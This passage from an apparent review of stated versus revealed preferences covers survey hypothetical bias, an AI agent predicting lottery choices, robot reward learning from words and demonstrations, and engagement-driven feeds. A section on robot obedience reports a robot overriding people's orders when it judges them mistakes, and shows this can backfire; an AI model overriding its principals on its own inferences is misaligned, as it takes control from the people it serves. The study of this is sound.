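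Buckell and Hess (2019), in *Stubbing out hypothetical bias*, apply this kind of correction to the tobacco market. They note that survey results can be wrong about how strongly people respond to a change as well as how many would buy, and that health economists seem to rarely use the simple corrections available.

In the patch example, the correction assumes the survey was wrong about the people who said they would buy a patch but didn't. That is right for a pharmacy deciding how many patches to stock. But more than 20% of smokers may be better off with a patch, since some of these people may have meant what they said and then given in to a craving.

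### Trains that did not run yet

Morikawa and colleagues applied the method to a rail operator that wanted to put better carriages on more of its trains. Only four of the 26 daily trains had them, at no extra fare, and those four were always full. The operator therefore could not tell from sales how many people would switch from buses and cars if more trains had the better carriages. The researchers asked bus and car passengers to rank train, bus and car under four scenarios, including one with 13 of the better trains a day.

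On business trips, people's real choices implied that an hour saved was worth about $10, while the survey answers implied about $3. The model that pooled both sources gave $4. Its estimate of μ, which compares the noise in the two sources, was 1.33. This was not significantly different from 1, so the two sources seemed about equally noisy.

The reported results also allow a rough test of whether one β fits both sources. The standard test takes the log-likelihood of the two separate models, subtracts that of the pooled model, and doubles the difference. The result is 14.3, well above the 7.8 threshold for rejecting shared tastes at the 5% level. The test somewhat exaggerates the evidence because it treats a passenger's answers to several scenarios as independent, but this survey still looks more like survey B than survey A.

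The pooled model predicted that more of the better trains would raise rail's share of trips by 3.9 percentage points. It also reproduced the existing shares almost exactly, but this is little evidence that the model is accurate, because the market constants guarantee a match whatever the value of β. The estimate of the better trains' appeal came entirely from the survey, so if passengers exaggerated it, the data on real choices could not correct the forecast.

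### What counts as noise?

The noise in these models includes mistakes and anything else that affects a choice but is missing from the model. If some commuters love driving and the analyst does not know which ones, their choices will look random. A difference in μ may therefore reflect differences between people.

Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007), in *Combining RP and SP data*, criticise a popular shortcut for estimating μ, which uses software designed for a different problem and treats all observations as independent. But several survey answers and a real choice from the same person are not independent. Someone who drives to work may favour the car in the survey out of habit, or the train because they are sick of traffic. If habit affects the answers, a model that treats them as independent evidence counts the habit twice. The same could happen with a smoker who says smoking is worth it mainly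 because they already smoke.

Hensher and colleagues fitted a more flexible model to the choices of commuters in six Australian cities. The model let tastes vary from person to person and let real choices influence survey answers. They found no significant influence of real choices on survey answers, and no significant difference in noise between the two. They suggest the second result may have arisen partly because the model captured differences between people that a simpler one would have counted as noise.

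### When the two sources disagree

*Ask a Hypothetical Question, Get a Valuable Answer?* (Azevedo, Herriges and Kling, 2000) used a 1997 survey of 6,000 Iowa residents to compare how often people visited wetlands with how often they said they would have gone if each trip had cost more. Its tests consistently rejected the idea that both sets of answers came from the same preferences.

A failed test does not show which source is wrong, and Azevedo and colleagues describe three schools of thought on how to interpret it. "RP-lovers" trust revealed preferences, so they would reject the survey or adjust it until it matches behaviour. "SP-lovers" trust stated preferences and blame the behavioural data. "Agnostics" expect both sources to be flawed and use the pooled model anyway.

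Evidence from people's real choices can be unreliable too. To work out what a wetland is worth to its visitors, an analyst can observe their trips but must partly guess what each trip cost them. The usual estimate adds the cost of driving to a fixed fraction of the person's wage for the time spent travelling. If a trip takes $10 of petrol and two hours, and the analyst values time at a third of a $30 hourly wage, the estimated cost is $30. For someone who enjoys the drive, the real cost may be only $10.

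Survey answers have their own problems. For example, people may answer as though they had more money to spend than they do, or may be unsure what they would do in an unfamiliar situation. Azevedo and colleagues argue that analysts' prior beliefs often determine which of these problems they test for and how they interpret the results.

Pooling the data, as the agnostic position does, is hard to justify once a test has rejected the hypothesis that both sources reflect the same tastes. The pooled β is then a compromise, and how close it is to each source's estimate depends partly on how much data that source supplies. In the rail study, pooling 434 survey choices with 255 real ones produced a value of time much closer to the survey's. Asking passengers more survey questions could have moved it closer still, even though the survey would have been no more trustworthy.

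### How much do people overstate what they would pay?

Estimates of hypothetical bias vary widely between reviews. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) combined 115 comparisons from 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. The bias was larger for expensive products and speciality goods. Indirect methods, which infer a price from people's choices between products, led to more overstatement than simply asking, although many researchers had expected them to be more accurate.

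Other reviews find larger gaps. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 valuation studies, finds that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of two. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reviews 159 comparisons and finds that hypothetical payments were 3.2 times as large as real ones on average.

However, Azevedo and colleagues cite a summary of 616 comparisons in which the ratio of stated to revealed values was generally close to 1, but ranged from 0.005 to about 10. This does not necessarily contradict the other reviews, because revealed values can come from calculations like the one for wetland trips. A ratio of 1 therefore does not always mean that people paid what they said they would.

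With results this varied, no single correction factor will work everywhere. *What Price Quitting?* asked smokers what cigarette price would make them seriously consider trying to quit, and about three-quarters could name one. The paper mentions advice from environmental researchers to divide hypothetical payments by two, but says it is unclear how to correct the smokers' answers, because cigarettes are addictive. If a smoker names $20 a pack and is still smoking at $25, they may have exaggerated how much they wanted to quit, or they may have tried to quit and failed. Discounting their stated wish to quit because they still smoke assumes that they exaggerated.

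In health, people's stated choices seem to predict who will accept something better than they predict who will turn it down. Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, pooled ten studies that compared real choices with predictions based on survey choices. The predictions were right for 89% of people who opted in but only 52% of those who did not, though the second figure is uncertain (95% interval 32% to 72%).

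Suppose 30 out of 100 smokers would actually attend a free course on quitting. At the pooled rates, we would expect from the survey that about 60 would attend. Fewer than half of those 60 would turn up, but about nine in ten of the other 40 would stay away. An assistant might therefore reasonably give more weight to a smoker's "no, I wouldn't go" than to a "yes", at least when forecasting attendance.

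### Using answers to sort people into types

Even badly exaggerated answers can be useful if they show what kind of person gave them. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, give the example of two job-seekers. One reports a 90% chance of taking a job whatever it pays, and the other reports a 90% chance if the wage is high and 10% otherwise. Both may overstate their willingness to work, but they clearly differ in how much they care about pay.

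This helps with a common problem in behavioural data. Suppose we want to know how many older workers would stop working if they fell ill. We cannot simply look at those who did fall ill, because they may have been less attached to work to begin with. Answers to an earlier survey let us compare like with like. Here are some made-up figures:

| Type, judged from survey answers | Share of all workers | Share of workers in poor health | Share of those in poor health who stop working |
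|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Ready to leave | 50% | 80% | 40% |

Of the workers in poor health, 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34% stop working. But if everyone were in poor health, the two types would be equally common, and only 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25% would stop. In general:

P(stop if in poor health) = Σₜ P(type t) · P(stop | poor health, type t)

To fill in the last column, we need answers and choices from the same people (matched data). Often a survey covers one group and the employment records cover another, sometimes because researchers worry that asking people about a decision will affect it. With unmatched data, we would know that 34% of workers in poor health stopped and that 20% of workers in poor health were committed, but not which of the committed workers stopped.

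We can still work out the extremes. If none of the committed workers stopped, then 42.5% of the others did, and the answer for the whole population is about 21%. If all the committed workers stopped, then only 17.5% of the others did, and the answer is about 59%. The second case is hard to believe, since it requires everyone who said they would stay to have left. If we assume that committed workers are no more likely to stop than the others, the upper limit falls to 34%. Méango and colleagues derive such limits for the general case and show how further assumptions narrow them.

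Méango and colleagues tested the method on Americans aged 50 to 65 who were in the labour force in 2016. A survey that year asked them how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good and if it was poor, and the next survey recorded what happened. Their answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by 24.2 percentage points. The estimate from actual outcomes was 15.8 points, or 13.8 when the researchers used the answers to sort people into types. When they treated the two surveys as unmatched and adjusted only for gender, the 95% range was about 4 to 23 points.

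People seem to have overestimated how much illness would affect their decision to work. Among those aged 60 to 65, their answers implied an effect of 24.9 points, compared with 10.8 in the outcomes. The gap was smaller among those in their fifties, for whom the figures were 24.0 and 18.2. The estimate of 13.8 has a standard error of about 4 points, so the data cannot show whether sorting people made any difference to the estimate of 15.8.

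The method allows the level of people's answers to be wrong by any amount, but it assumes that the same underlying traits drive both answers and choices, and that people with different traits answer differently. The last assumption would fail for smokers who all tell the doctor they want to quit out of politeness. Méango and colleagues also prove that answers that sort people only roughly are of little use. If a survey records only a broad range for each answer, then without further assumptions, even matched data narrow the limits only when everyone in some range who faced the situation made the same choice. A yes-or-no question such as "Do you want to quit?" would sort smokers very roughly.

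### Instructions or past choices?

Someone who delegates decisions to an AI agent can tell it what they want or let it see what they have chosen before. Ellis and Huang's experiment compares the two. Unlike in most surveys, the statements had consequences, because the agent's choices could determine the subject's bonus.

The 267 subjects wrote their instructions with their first 13 lottery choices in view, then decided whether the agent should receive the instructions or the choices. Finally, they chose between 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the agents. Ellis and Huang used Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent and measured how many of the new choices it predicted correctly:

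| What the agent received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |

Without knowing anything about the subject, the agent could predict nearly two-thirds of the choices. Reading the instructions raised its accuracy by six percentage points, and seeing 13 of the subject's choices raised it by nine. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, but only if they came from the harder questions. With two from easy questions, where almost everyone chooses the same lottery, the agent reached only 68%. A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices did about as well as the agent, with 75%, so the agent was probably not missing much in the data.

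The AI-written instructions show that words can convey most of what the choices do. They were more than six times as long as the subjects' own and much more likely to mention "expected" and "value", while subjects more often wrote about the "highest" payment or the "chance" of winning. When Ellis and Huang repeated the test with GPT-5.4, it reached only 71% with the instructions it wrote, no better than with the subjects' own. But it reached 74% with Claude's instructions, so the difference came from how the instructions were written.

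The results varied by subject. Choices were the better predictor for 46% of subjects, instructions were better for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Excluding the ties, 56% of subjects picked the source that predicted them better, which is not reliably above chance. Those who preferred their own instructions tended to think the instructions would predict better, but on average the instructions did worse.

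For about a quarter of the predictions, a person's instructions and their real choices pointed to different lotteries, so an agent given both had to side with one. In these cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Ellis and Huang link the difference to training, since Anthropic puts more emphasis on a user's stated goals, but they did not test that explanation.

Overall, the choices were right about 3.4 percentage points more often than the instructions. This gap must come entirely from the quarter of cases where the two disagreed, so we estimate that the choices were right in about 57% of conflicts and the instructions in about 43%. When the two agreed, they were right about 80% of the time. Claude's preference for the instructions would have made it slightly worse than a coin toss at resolving conflicts, unless it was good at spotting which instructions to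 follow.

But "right" here means matching the subject's later choices, so an agent that has learned a bias from earlier choices will score well for repeating it. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their statements and choices differ because of temptation or the wish to look good, and they leave such cases to later work.

The problem already arises with their lotteries, where some subjects took a sure payment over an 80% chance of a larger one, but switched to the larger one when both chances were a quarter as high. This breaks a standard rule of rational choice, that scaling down both chances by the same factor should not change which lottery is better. The more often subjects broke rules like this, the bigger the advantage of choices over instructions. Among subjects who never did, the advantage was not significant.

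Ellis and Huang suggest that these subjects may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Some of them may instead be making mistakes. Suppose a subject writes "always take the higher average payout" and then takes a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40, which is worth $32 on average. The experiment counts an agent that followed the instruction as wrong. But if the subject saw the instruction and the choice side by side and would stand by the instruction, the agent did what they wanted. Researchers could find out by showing subjects each conflict and letting them change either the choice or the instruction, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with their rules.

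## How do systems combine instructions with demonstrations, and which wins in a conflict?

Ellis and Huang's agent had to decide whether to follow a person's instructions or their past choices whenever the two pointed to different lotteries. Robots and AI assistants face the same problem when people both tell and show them what to do. Many methods for combining instructions with demonstrations start by treating everything a person says or does as a choice.

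### Every signal as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the softmax formula to almost any signal a person might give a robot. The designer has to specify which options the person was choosing from and what each would mean for the robot's behaviour. For example, a person can press a robot's off switch, which makes it stop where it is, or leave the switch alone, which lets it carry on. If the person presses the switch, the robot can infer that they think stopping is better than whatever it was about to do.

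A person giving an instruction chooses it from the things they could have said. If someone tells a robot "do not go into the water", the robot could comply by never moving. But a person who wanted that would probably have said "stay there", so the robot should infer that they want it to do its job on dry land.

The probability of choosing option c is:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

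Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c leads to, and the sum runs over all the options. β is how reliably the person picks the better option, like α in the earlier models, but each kind of signal can have its own β. To combine several signals, the system multiplies their probabilities:

P(all signals | r) = P(c₁ | r) · P(c₂ | r) · …

Suppose we want to know whether someone values health or taste, and we start with even odds. At each meal they choose between a salad and a donut. The salad is one unit better if they value health, and the donut is one unit better if they value taste. With β = 1 for meals, they choose the donut 73% of the time if they value taste and 27% if they value health. Each donut choice therefore multiplies the odds that they value taste by about 2.7, which adds 1 to the log odds.

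The person also says "I want to eat healthily", when they could have said "I want to eat tasty food". If the gap between these two is also one unit, but β = 2 for statements, the statement adds 2 to the log-odds for health.

| Evidence so far | Log-odds for health | Probability of health |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| The statement | 2 | 88% |
| The statement and one donut | 1 | 73% |
| The statement and two donuts | 0 | 50% |
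| The statement and three donuts | −1 | 27% |

So the statement outweighs one donut but not three. With β = 4 for statements, health would still be at 73% after the third donut. β works much like the scale parameter in the economists' survey models, and whoever sets it largely decides which signal the system treats as the error.

### Three donuts may be one piece of evidence

Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities only if the signals are independent once we know what the person values. Donut choices may well not be. Suppose an open box of donuts sits on the person's desk all week. As before, 27% of people who value health give in, as do 73% of those who value taste, but anyone who gives in now eats a donut every day.

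Three donuts are then exactly as probable as one. Together they add 1 to the log-odds for taste, so health stays at 73%. A system that counted them as independent would add 3 and put health at 27%. After five donuts it would put health at 5%, although the last four added no information. The same problem arose with Laidlaw and Dragan's walker, who took the same route to work four days running.

Real cases are probably somewhere in between, because people partly decide afresh each day. Statements can also overlap, so someone who tells ten friends about a new diet has given us little more evidence than someone who tells one.

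Even when the system counts the donuts correctly, the first one still counts as evidence for taste. If the open box tempted everyone equally, whatever they valued, the donuts would be no evidence and health would stay at 88%. To get that answer and still learn from other meals, the system needs a model of temptation.

Jeon and colleagues also point out that a person's choice of signal is itself informative. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have nudged its arm presumably thinks a nudge would not have been enough. In the paper's simulations, demonstrations were the most informative signal when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons between two options became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

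### What words add to demonstrations

Words are good at showing which features matter to a person, and demonstrations are better at showing how much. Suppose a traveller asks for "the JetBlue flight", which costs $300, when a flight on another airline costs $250. We might conclude from the choice alone that the traveller likes expensive flights, and we would not know from the words alone whether they would pay $5 or $500 extra for JetBlue. With both, we can infer that the airline matters to them and is probably worth at least $50 extra.

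Early work tried to get as much as possible from the words. In a game that Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, designed, a learner steers a robot to collect coloured shapes. A teacher who can see what each shape is worth then comments in a chat window. The researchers' program scores how positive each comment is, works out what it refers to, and fits this equation:

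sentiment = f · w + noise

f records which features the comment is about, and w is what those features are worth. "Good job" refers to the shapes the robot has just collected, "top left would have been better" to the shapes in that corner, and "I think yellow is bad" to a colour. In each case, the program looks for values of w that would explain the teacher's tone.

With live teachers, a program that took comments literally earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds. Adding two assumptions about how people talk raised this to 42.8%, close to the 44.3% that human learners had earned. The first was that a bare mention, such as "pink circles", is praise, and the second was that anything the teacher leaves out is not worth collecting. The second assumption works in a game where the teacher can see every value and has good reason to mention the important ones. It would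 not have worked for the traveller who asked for the cheapest flight to Washington and did not think to rule out a long layover.

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) used both what people said and the option they were referring to to infer their preferences. The researchers gave each user preferences about eight flight features, such as airline and price, and asked the user to describe the best of three flights to an assistant. Their model assumes that people choose their words partly to get the right flight booked now and partly to describe what they like in general.

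The model then tried to pick the best of three new flights, based on the preferences it had inferred. It was right 59.1% of the time when it used both kinds of information, 57.8% when it used only the general description, and 52.8% when it used only the flight that the words referred to. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

The description helped most at the start, because people tended to mention their strongest preferences first. After that they often repeated themselves, while each new flight still added information about their weaker preferences. A system that treated every repetition as fresh evidence would make the same mistake as with the donuts.

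These users never clicked on a flight, so the model had to infer which one they meant. They were also following preferences the researchers had given them, and weren't tempted to act against them or trying to impress anyone. The experiment shows that words and choices can complement each other when both are sincere, but it doesn't show what to do when they conflict.

### Using words to decide what to ignore

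*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) separates the roles of instructions and demonstrations more explicitly. A robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table, past a laptop, towards a person. If someone guides the arm in a curve around the laptop, the curve may also bring the mug closer to the person. With only a few demonstrations, a neural network could easily learn that being close to the person is what matters.

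The robot describes the scene with 19 numbers, which cover the position and rotation of its gripper and the positions of the objects and the person. A language model reads the instruction, such as "stay away from the laptop", and marks which of these numbers matter. The reward function is a neural network, and training minimises the sum of two penalties:

total penalty = demonstration penalty + λ · masking penalty

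The demonstration penalty is high when the reward function makes the demonstrations improbable, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The masking penalty measures how much the reward changes when the program randomly changes a number that the language model marked as irrelevant. λ sets the weight of the masking penalty.

Training therefore discourages the network from using the numbers that the language model marked as irrelevant, but the network still receives them as input. When Hwang and colleagues deleted those numbers instead, the system did much worse in cases where the language model had marked the wrong ones.

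Demonstrations can also clarify an instruction. If the person says only "stay away", a language model compares their demonstration with the shortest path to infer what they were avoiding. The model recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time.

The method did up to 15% better than earlier ones that gave the network the instruction as an extra input, and it needed up to 4.7 times less data. In a test on a real robot arm, with demonstrations from two experts, the gap between the paths it chose and the best available path was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier approach.

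Masked IRL treats any pattern in the demonstrations as a coincidence if the instruction does not cover it. This is reasonable if the instruction covers everything that matters, as it did in the main experiments, where the researchers wrote the instructions to match the rewards. But a person who asks the robot to avoid the laptop may take for granted that the mug will stay upright. If the language model marks the mug's tilt as irrelevant, training will penalise the network for responding to it, even if the person held the mug level in every demonstration.

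*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) instead changes the words to fit the demonstrations. A model watches a robot and judges whether it has done what the instruction asks, but with the original wording, the model tends to give the reward before the robot has finished. The method therefore tries new wordings until the judgements fit three expert demonstrations. Some of the best wordings describe things that are not in the scene, so they seem to work because they suit the model, not because they express what a person meant.

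### Adding the two rewards together

In all these cases, one signal fills gaps in the other. In an example from Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, a user tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase that is in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she took care not to break it. The researchers add what the robot infers to what the user specified:

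R_final = R_inferred + λ · R_specified

With a suitable λ, the robot goes round the vase. In another test, the user specified nothing, and the robot inferred from two apples in a basket that it should pick more. The researchers had to tune λ, and they could check the results against the user's true reward because they had written it themselves, which would not be possible for a household robot.

Adding rewards works less well when the two sources really disagree. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of a user who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Suppose, using some numbers from the paper's experiments, that her statement implies a reward of 3 for toast, 1 for pasta and 0 for cake, while her behaviour implies 3 for cake, 1 for pasta and 0 for toast.

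If λ is the weight on the statement, the sum is 3λ for toast, 3 for cake and 1 + λ for pasta. The robot will always make toast if λ is above 1 and always make cake if it is below 1. The sum is a single reward function that doesn't show the disagreement, so it gives the robot no reason to hesitate. The paper that proposed adding the rewards notes that they could conflict, and suggests that the robot might do better to tell the user and ask.

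### Keeping both possibilities open

Krasheninnikov and colleagues start from the fact that at least one of the two models of the user must be wrong. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, which the system interpreting her words did not allow for. Or she may want to eat healthily but give in to cake, and the system that learned from her behaviour did not allow for temptation.

Multiplying probabilities can go badly wrong here. Suppose the models give a one-in-a-million chance that she would have said "toast" if she preferred cake, and a one-in-100-million chance that she would have eaten so much cake if she preferred toast. Starting from even odds, the system would be 99% sure that she prefers cake. But this confidence comes from comparing two tiny probabilities, at least one of which came from a misspecified model, so it would be more sensible for the system to become less certain.

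Their flight example shows what the system should be uncertain about. A user says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually picked cheap ones. Her words imply that she would pay $9 to save an hour, and her past choices imply about 11 cents. (The prices are unrealistic, to keep the sums simple.) We can work out which flight is best for each value of her time:

| Flight | Best if an hour is worth |
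|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | Less than $0.25 |
| $2, 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6, 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | More than $3 |

If the assistant added the two reward functions with equal weight, it would value an hour at $1 and book the $2 flight, although neither reward function ranks that flight highest. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the assistant should treat all four flights as possibilities and check with her before booking.

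Their method, multitask inverse reward design, represents this kind of uncertainty by mixing behaviours. For the toast and cake, it picks a proportion at random, such as 30% toast and 70% cake, and simulates runs in which the robot pursues toast 30% of the time and cake the rest. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function that would explain them all. Repeating this with other proportions gives a spread of reward functions between the two sources.

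Following any reward function in this spread gives an expected result at least as good as following the worse of the two sources, whatever the user really wants. If the sources agree about something, such as using soap to wash the dishes, every reward function in the spread agrees too, so the robot does not need to ask about it.

But the user's true preference may not be a mixture of the two behaviours. She may have exaggerated her love of toast and may eat cake only because it is there, when she would really prefer pasta. A second version of the method allows for this by letting the weight on each food come from either source. One combination takes the 0 for cake from her statement and the 0 for toast from her behaviour, so pasta has the highest weight.

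The researchers tested how cautiously a robot would act with each version in a small simulated kitchen. The robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it cannot undo any of these steps. It penalizes each possible action by how much that action would reduce its ability to satisfy the preferences it still considers possible. With the first version, the robot makes dough, which both cake and toast need, and then stops. With the second, it leaves the flour alone because the user might want pasta.

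So the second version protects against more kinds of error but gets less done. Both versions sometimes did nothing when making dough was clearly the right choice. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot asks the user.

Asking seems most useful for the flights, because the user can look at four actual options and think about what an hour is worth to her. Asking may not help much with the cake, since she has already said she wants toast.

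The method assumes that the truth lies somewhere between the user's words and behaviour, so it treats neither as the error. If both are misleading in the same way, neither version of the method is likely to correct the mistake.

### Letting the instruction win

Another response is to follow the instruction wherever it is explicit and the demonstrations everywhere else. In *JEDI*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a robot that behaves roughly this way. It condenses each demonstration into a short summary, then acts on the summaries together with the instruction.

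The researchers compared JEDI with a baseline whose summaries only have to help the robot choose its actions. JEDI's summaries must also help predict what the robot will see at the next important moment, such as when it grips an object. Training penalises a summary if one from a different task, or from the same task done differently, would predict this nearly as well. The summaries therefore have to retain details such as which object the person picked up first. The researchers also left out the instruction half the time during training, so that the robot learned to work from demonstrations alone.

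In the test for conflicts, a robot had to put away two objects in a simulated scene. It had eight demonstrations and an instruction that either left the order open or specified it with a word such as "before" or "after".

| Situation | Measure | JEDI | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction leaves the order open | Followed the demonstrated order | 84.1% | 52.2% |
| Instruction and demonstrations agree | Finished in the instructed order | 71% | 68% |
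| Demonstrations show the opposite order | Finished in the instructed order | 78.8% | 45.0% |

The figures of 71% and 68% combine the results for standard and reworded instructions to give 80 runs, the same number as for the conflicts. Contrary demonstrations lowered the baseline's score by more than 20 percentage points. They did not appear to lower JEDI's score, which was slightly higher in conflicts, probably by chance. On a real robot with eight videos of human hands as demonstrations, JEDI followed the instruction in eight out of ten conflicts. In one of the two tasks, the instruction was to deal with a green object first, but the person in the videos had started with a red one.

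Liang and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the robot followed the instruction. The results therefore show that JEDI follows instructions, but not that the person would want it to. For tidying up, it is reasonable to assume that an explicit instruction is a better guide than past behavior to what someone wants this time. If a smoker who wants to quit tells an assistant not to buy cigarettes, an assistant using the same rule would comply despite a year of purchases. But it would also buy a pack for someone who had gone a month without smoking and asked for one during a craving.

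Sometimes a robot ignores an instruction even though no one designed it to. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports that earlier, weaker versions of its robot model often continued their current action after the instruction changed. If the gripper had nearly reached one object, it tended to pick that object up even when the new instruction named another. The researchers suspect the cause is the training data, in which a gripper that reaches an object usually grasps it.

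### When should a robot disobey?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, ask when a robot that tries to help a person should do something other than what the person has ordered. They measure the benefit of disobedience by the average extra reward from the robot's own choice:

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

A robot that always obeys has Δ = 0. In Milli and colleagues' model, the person knows what they want but makes random slips when giving orders. The robot infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and does whatever is best by that estimate. They prove that Δ is never negative if the robot's model of the person is right and it uses the evidence as well as possible. Such a robot always obeys only if the person never slips.

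Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee by one unit but, with the same noise as before, orders coffee 27% of the time by accident. The robot starts with even odds. If the first order is for coffee, the robot obeys because coffee is the better guess. After seven orders for tea and three for coffee, the odds are about 55 to 1 that the person prefers tea. Another order for coffee lowers them only to 20 to 1, so the robot brings tea anyway. Once it is sure of the preference, it gains an average of 0.27 units per order compared with a robot that always obeys. The robot can gain more when a person makes more mistakes, but it also takes longer to learn what that person wants.

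Suppose the person never makes a slip, but likes coffee in the morning and tea for the rest of the day. Three orders in ten are for coffee. If the robot's model does not include the time of day, the robot will treat the coffee orders as slips and eventually bring tea every morning. If tea in the morning is one unit worse than coffee, Δ is −0.3, and the person would be better off with a robot that did as it was told.

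Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Robots whose models left out features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. When the models instead included irrelevant features, the robots obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than those that always obeyed. It therefore seems safer to include too many features in a robot's model than too few.

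They also propose that a robot check its model by obeying for a trial period, such as the first ten orders, and testing whether the model can explain each order taken by itself. Suppose a robot assumes that the value of a drink rises or falls steadily with its size. Under that assumption, a medium drink can never be better than both a small and a large one, so an order for a medium suggests that the model is missing something. If this happens often, the robot should keep obeying.

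Each order makes sense by itself as a preference for that drink, though, so this check would miss the mistake about morning coffee and the robot would start bringing tea.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. A robot can also refuse openly and suggest an alternative. In a scenario from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for refusing orders, a supervisor asks a robot to lift a crate heavier than the robot's lifting limit, and the robot can offer to fetch a dolly. Refusing is easier to justify here because it depends on the robot's known lifting limit, not on a guess about what the supervisor values.

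The proof that disobedience benefits the person also assumes that the person's mistakes are random, so it does not cover someone who orders cigarettes every day because of a craving. To help that person by disobeying, the robot would need a model of temptation. But with that model, it might also refuse to buy cigarettes for Dev, who understands the risk and is content to smoke, because it could attribute each repeated order to another craving.

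## What goes wrong when a platform treats engagement as preference?

Users rarely tell a social media platform what to show them, so it chooses the next post or video mostly from records of what people clicked on and how long they stayed. Platforms usually rank content by the engagement they predict it will get, which treats time and clicks as revealed preferences. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

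Many people regret the time they spend on these platforms. One explanation is that platforms earn money from attention. Kleinberg and colleagues instead model a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, and show that it can still serve them badly if it treats engagement as a sign of happiness.

### Two systems and four numbers

In the model, a person goes through a feed one item at a time. An impulsive system 1 reacts to the current item, and if the item appeals to it, the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise a forward-looking system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four numbers describe the situation:

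- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is what the person could have got from doing something else in the same time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness.

A visit has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 loses interest, which happens with probability 1 − q after each item. This phase therefore lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each worth v − W more than the alternative.

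In the second phase, the person has had enough but cannot leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. They stay for one more item with probability p, for a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) items on average. These items are worth nothing to system 2, and each costs W in lost time. Adding the two phases together gives:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

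expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, system 2 foresees this and the person does not visit at all. With v = 2 and W = 1, four feeds compare as follows:

| Feed | p | q | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the person will tolerate | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0 | 8/9 | 9 | 9 |

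The second and fourth feeds both produce sessions of nine items. In one, the person wanted all nine, and in the other they wanted five and got stuck for four more. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell these apart. It would also count switching from the first feed to the second as an improvement, although the person loses four-fifths of the benefit.

Suppose the platform can change only p and keeps whichever setting produces the longest sessions. Each unwanted item makes the session one item longer and leaves the person W worse off, so sessions lengthen as p rises, until the person stops visiting. The longest sessions therefore come at the highest p the person will tolerate, where a visit is worth no more to them than whatever else they would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whatever the values of v, W and q, as long as the feed was worth visiting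 at p = 0. In the example, sessions would grow from five items to ten as p rises to 5/6, then drop to zero just above that as the person goes "cold turkey".

The person quits at the right moment only because system 2 predicts system 1 correctly. Someone who thought p was 0.8 when it was really 0.9 would expect to gain 1 from each visit but actually lose 4. They might keep visiting for some time, with sessions averaging 14 items.

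### When engagement is a good guide

Some moreishness can be good for the person, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose each item's value rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. The best feed for the person then has p = 0.5. Its sessions last six items, one of them unwanted, and a visit is worth 6, compared with 5 when nothing is moreish. But a platform that maximised engagement would raise p to about 0.9, where sessions last nearly 14 items and a visit is again worth nothing.

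Engagement can also mislead when no temptation is involved. Someone who wants to fix a dripping tap may find what they need in two short videos worth 4 each, which gives a utility of 6 after subtracting 1 per video for their time. A series of five slower videos worth 1.5 each gives only 2.5, but the person watches all five because they need the whole series. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, more engaging content can have lower utility only if it is more moreish or if it holds people's interest for longer while being worth less per item.

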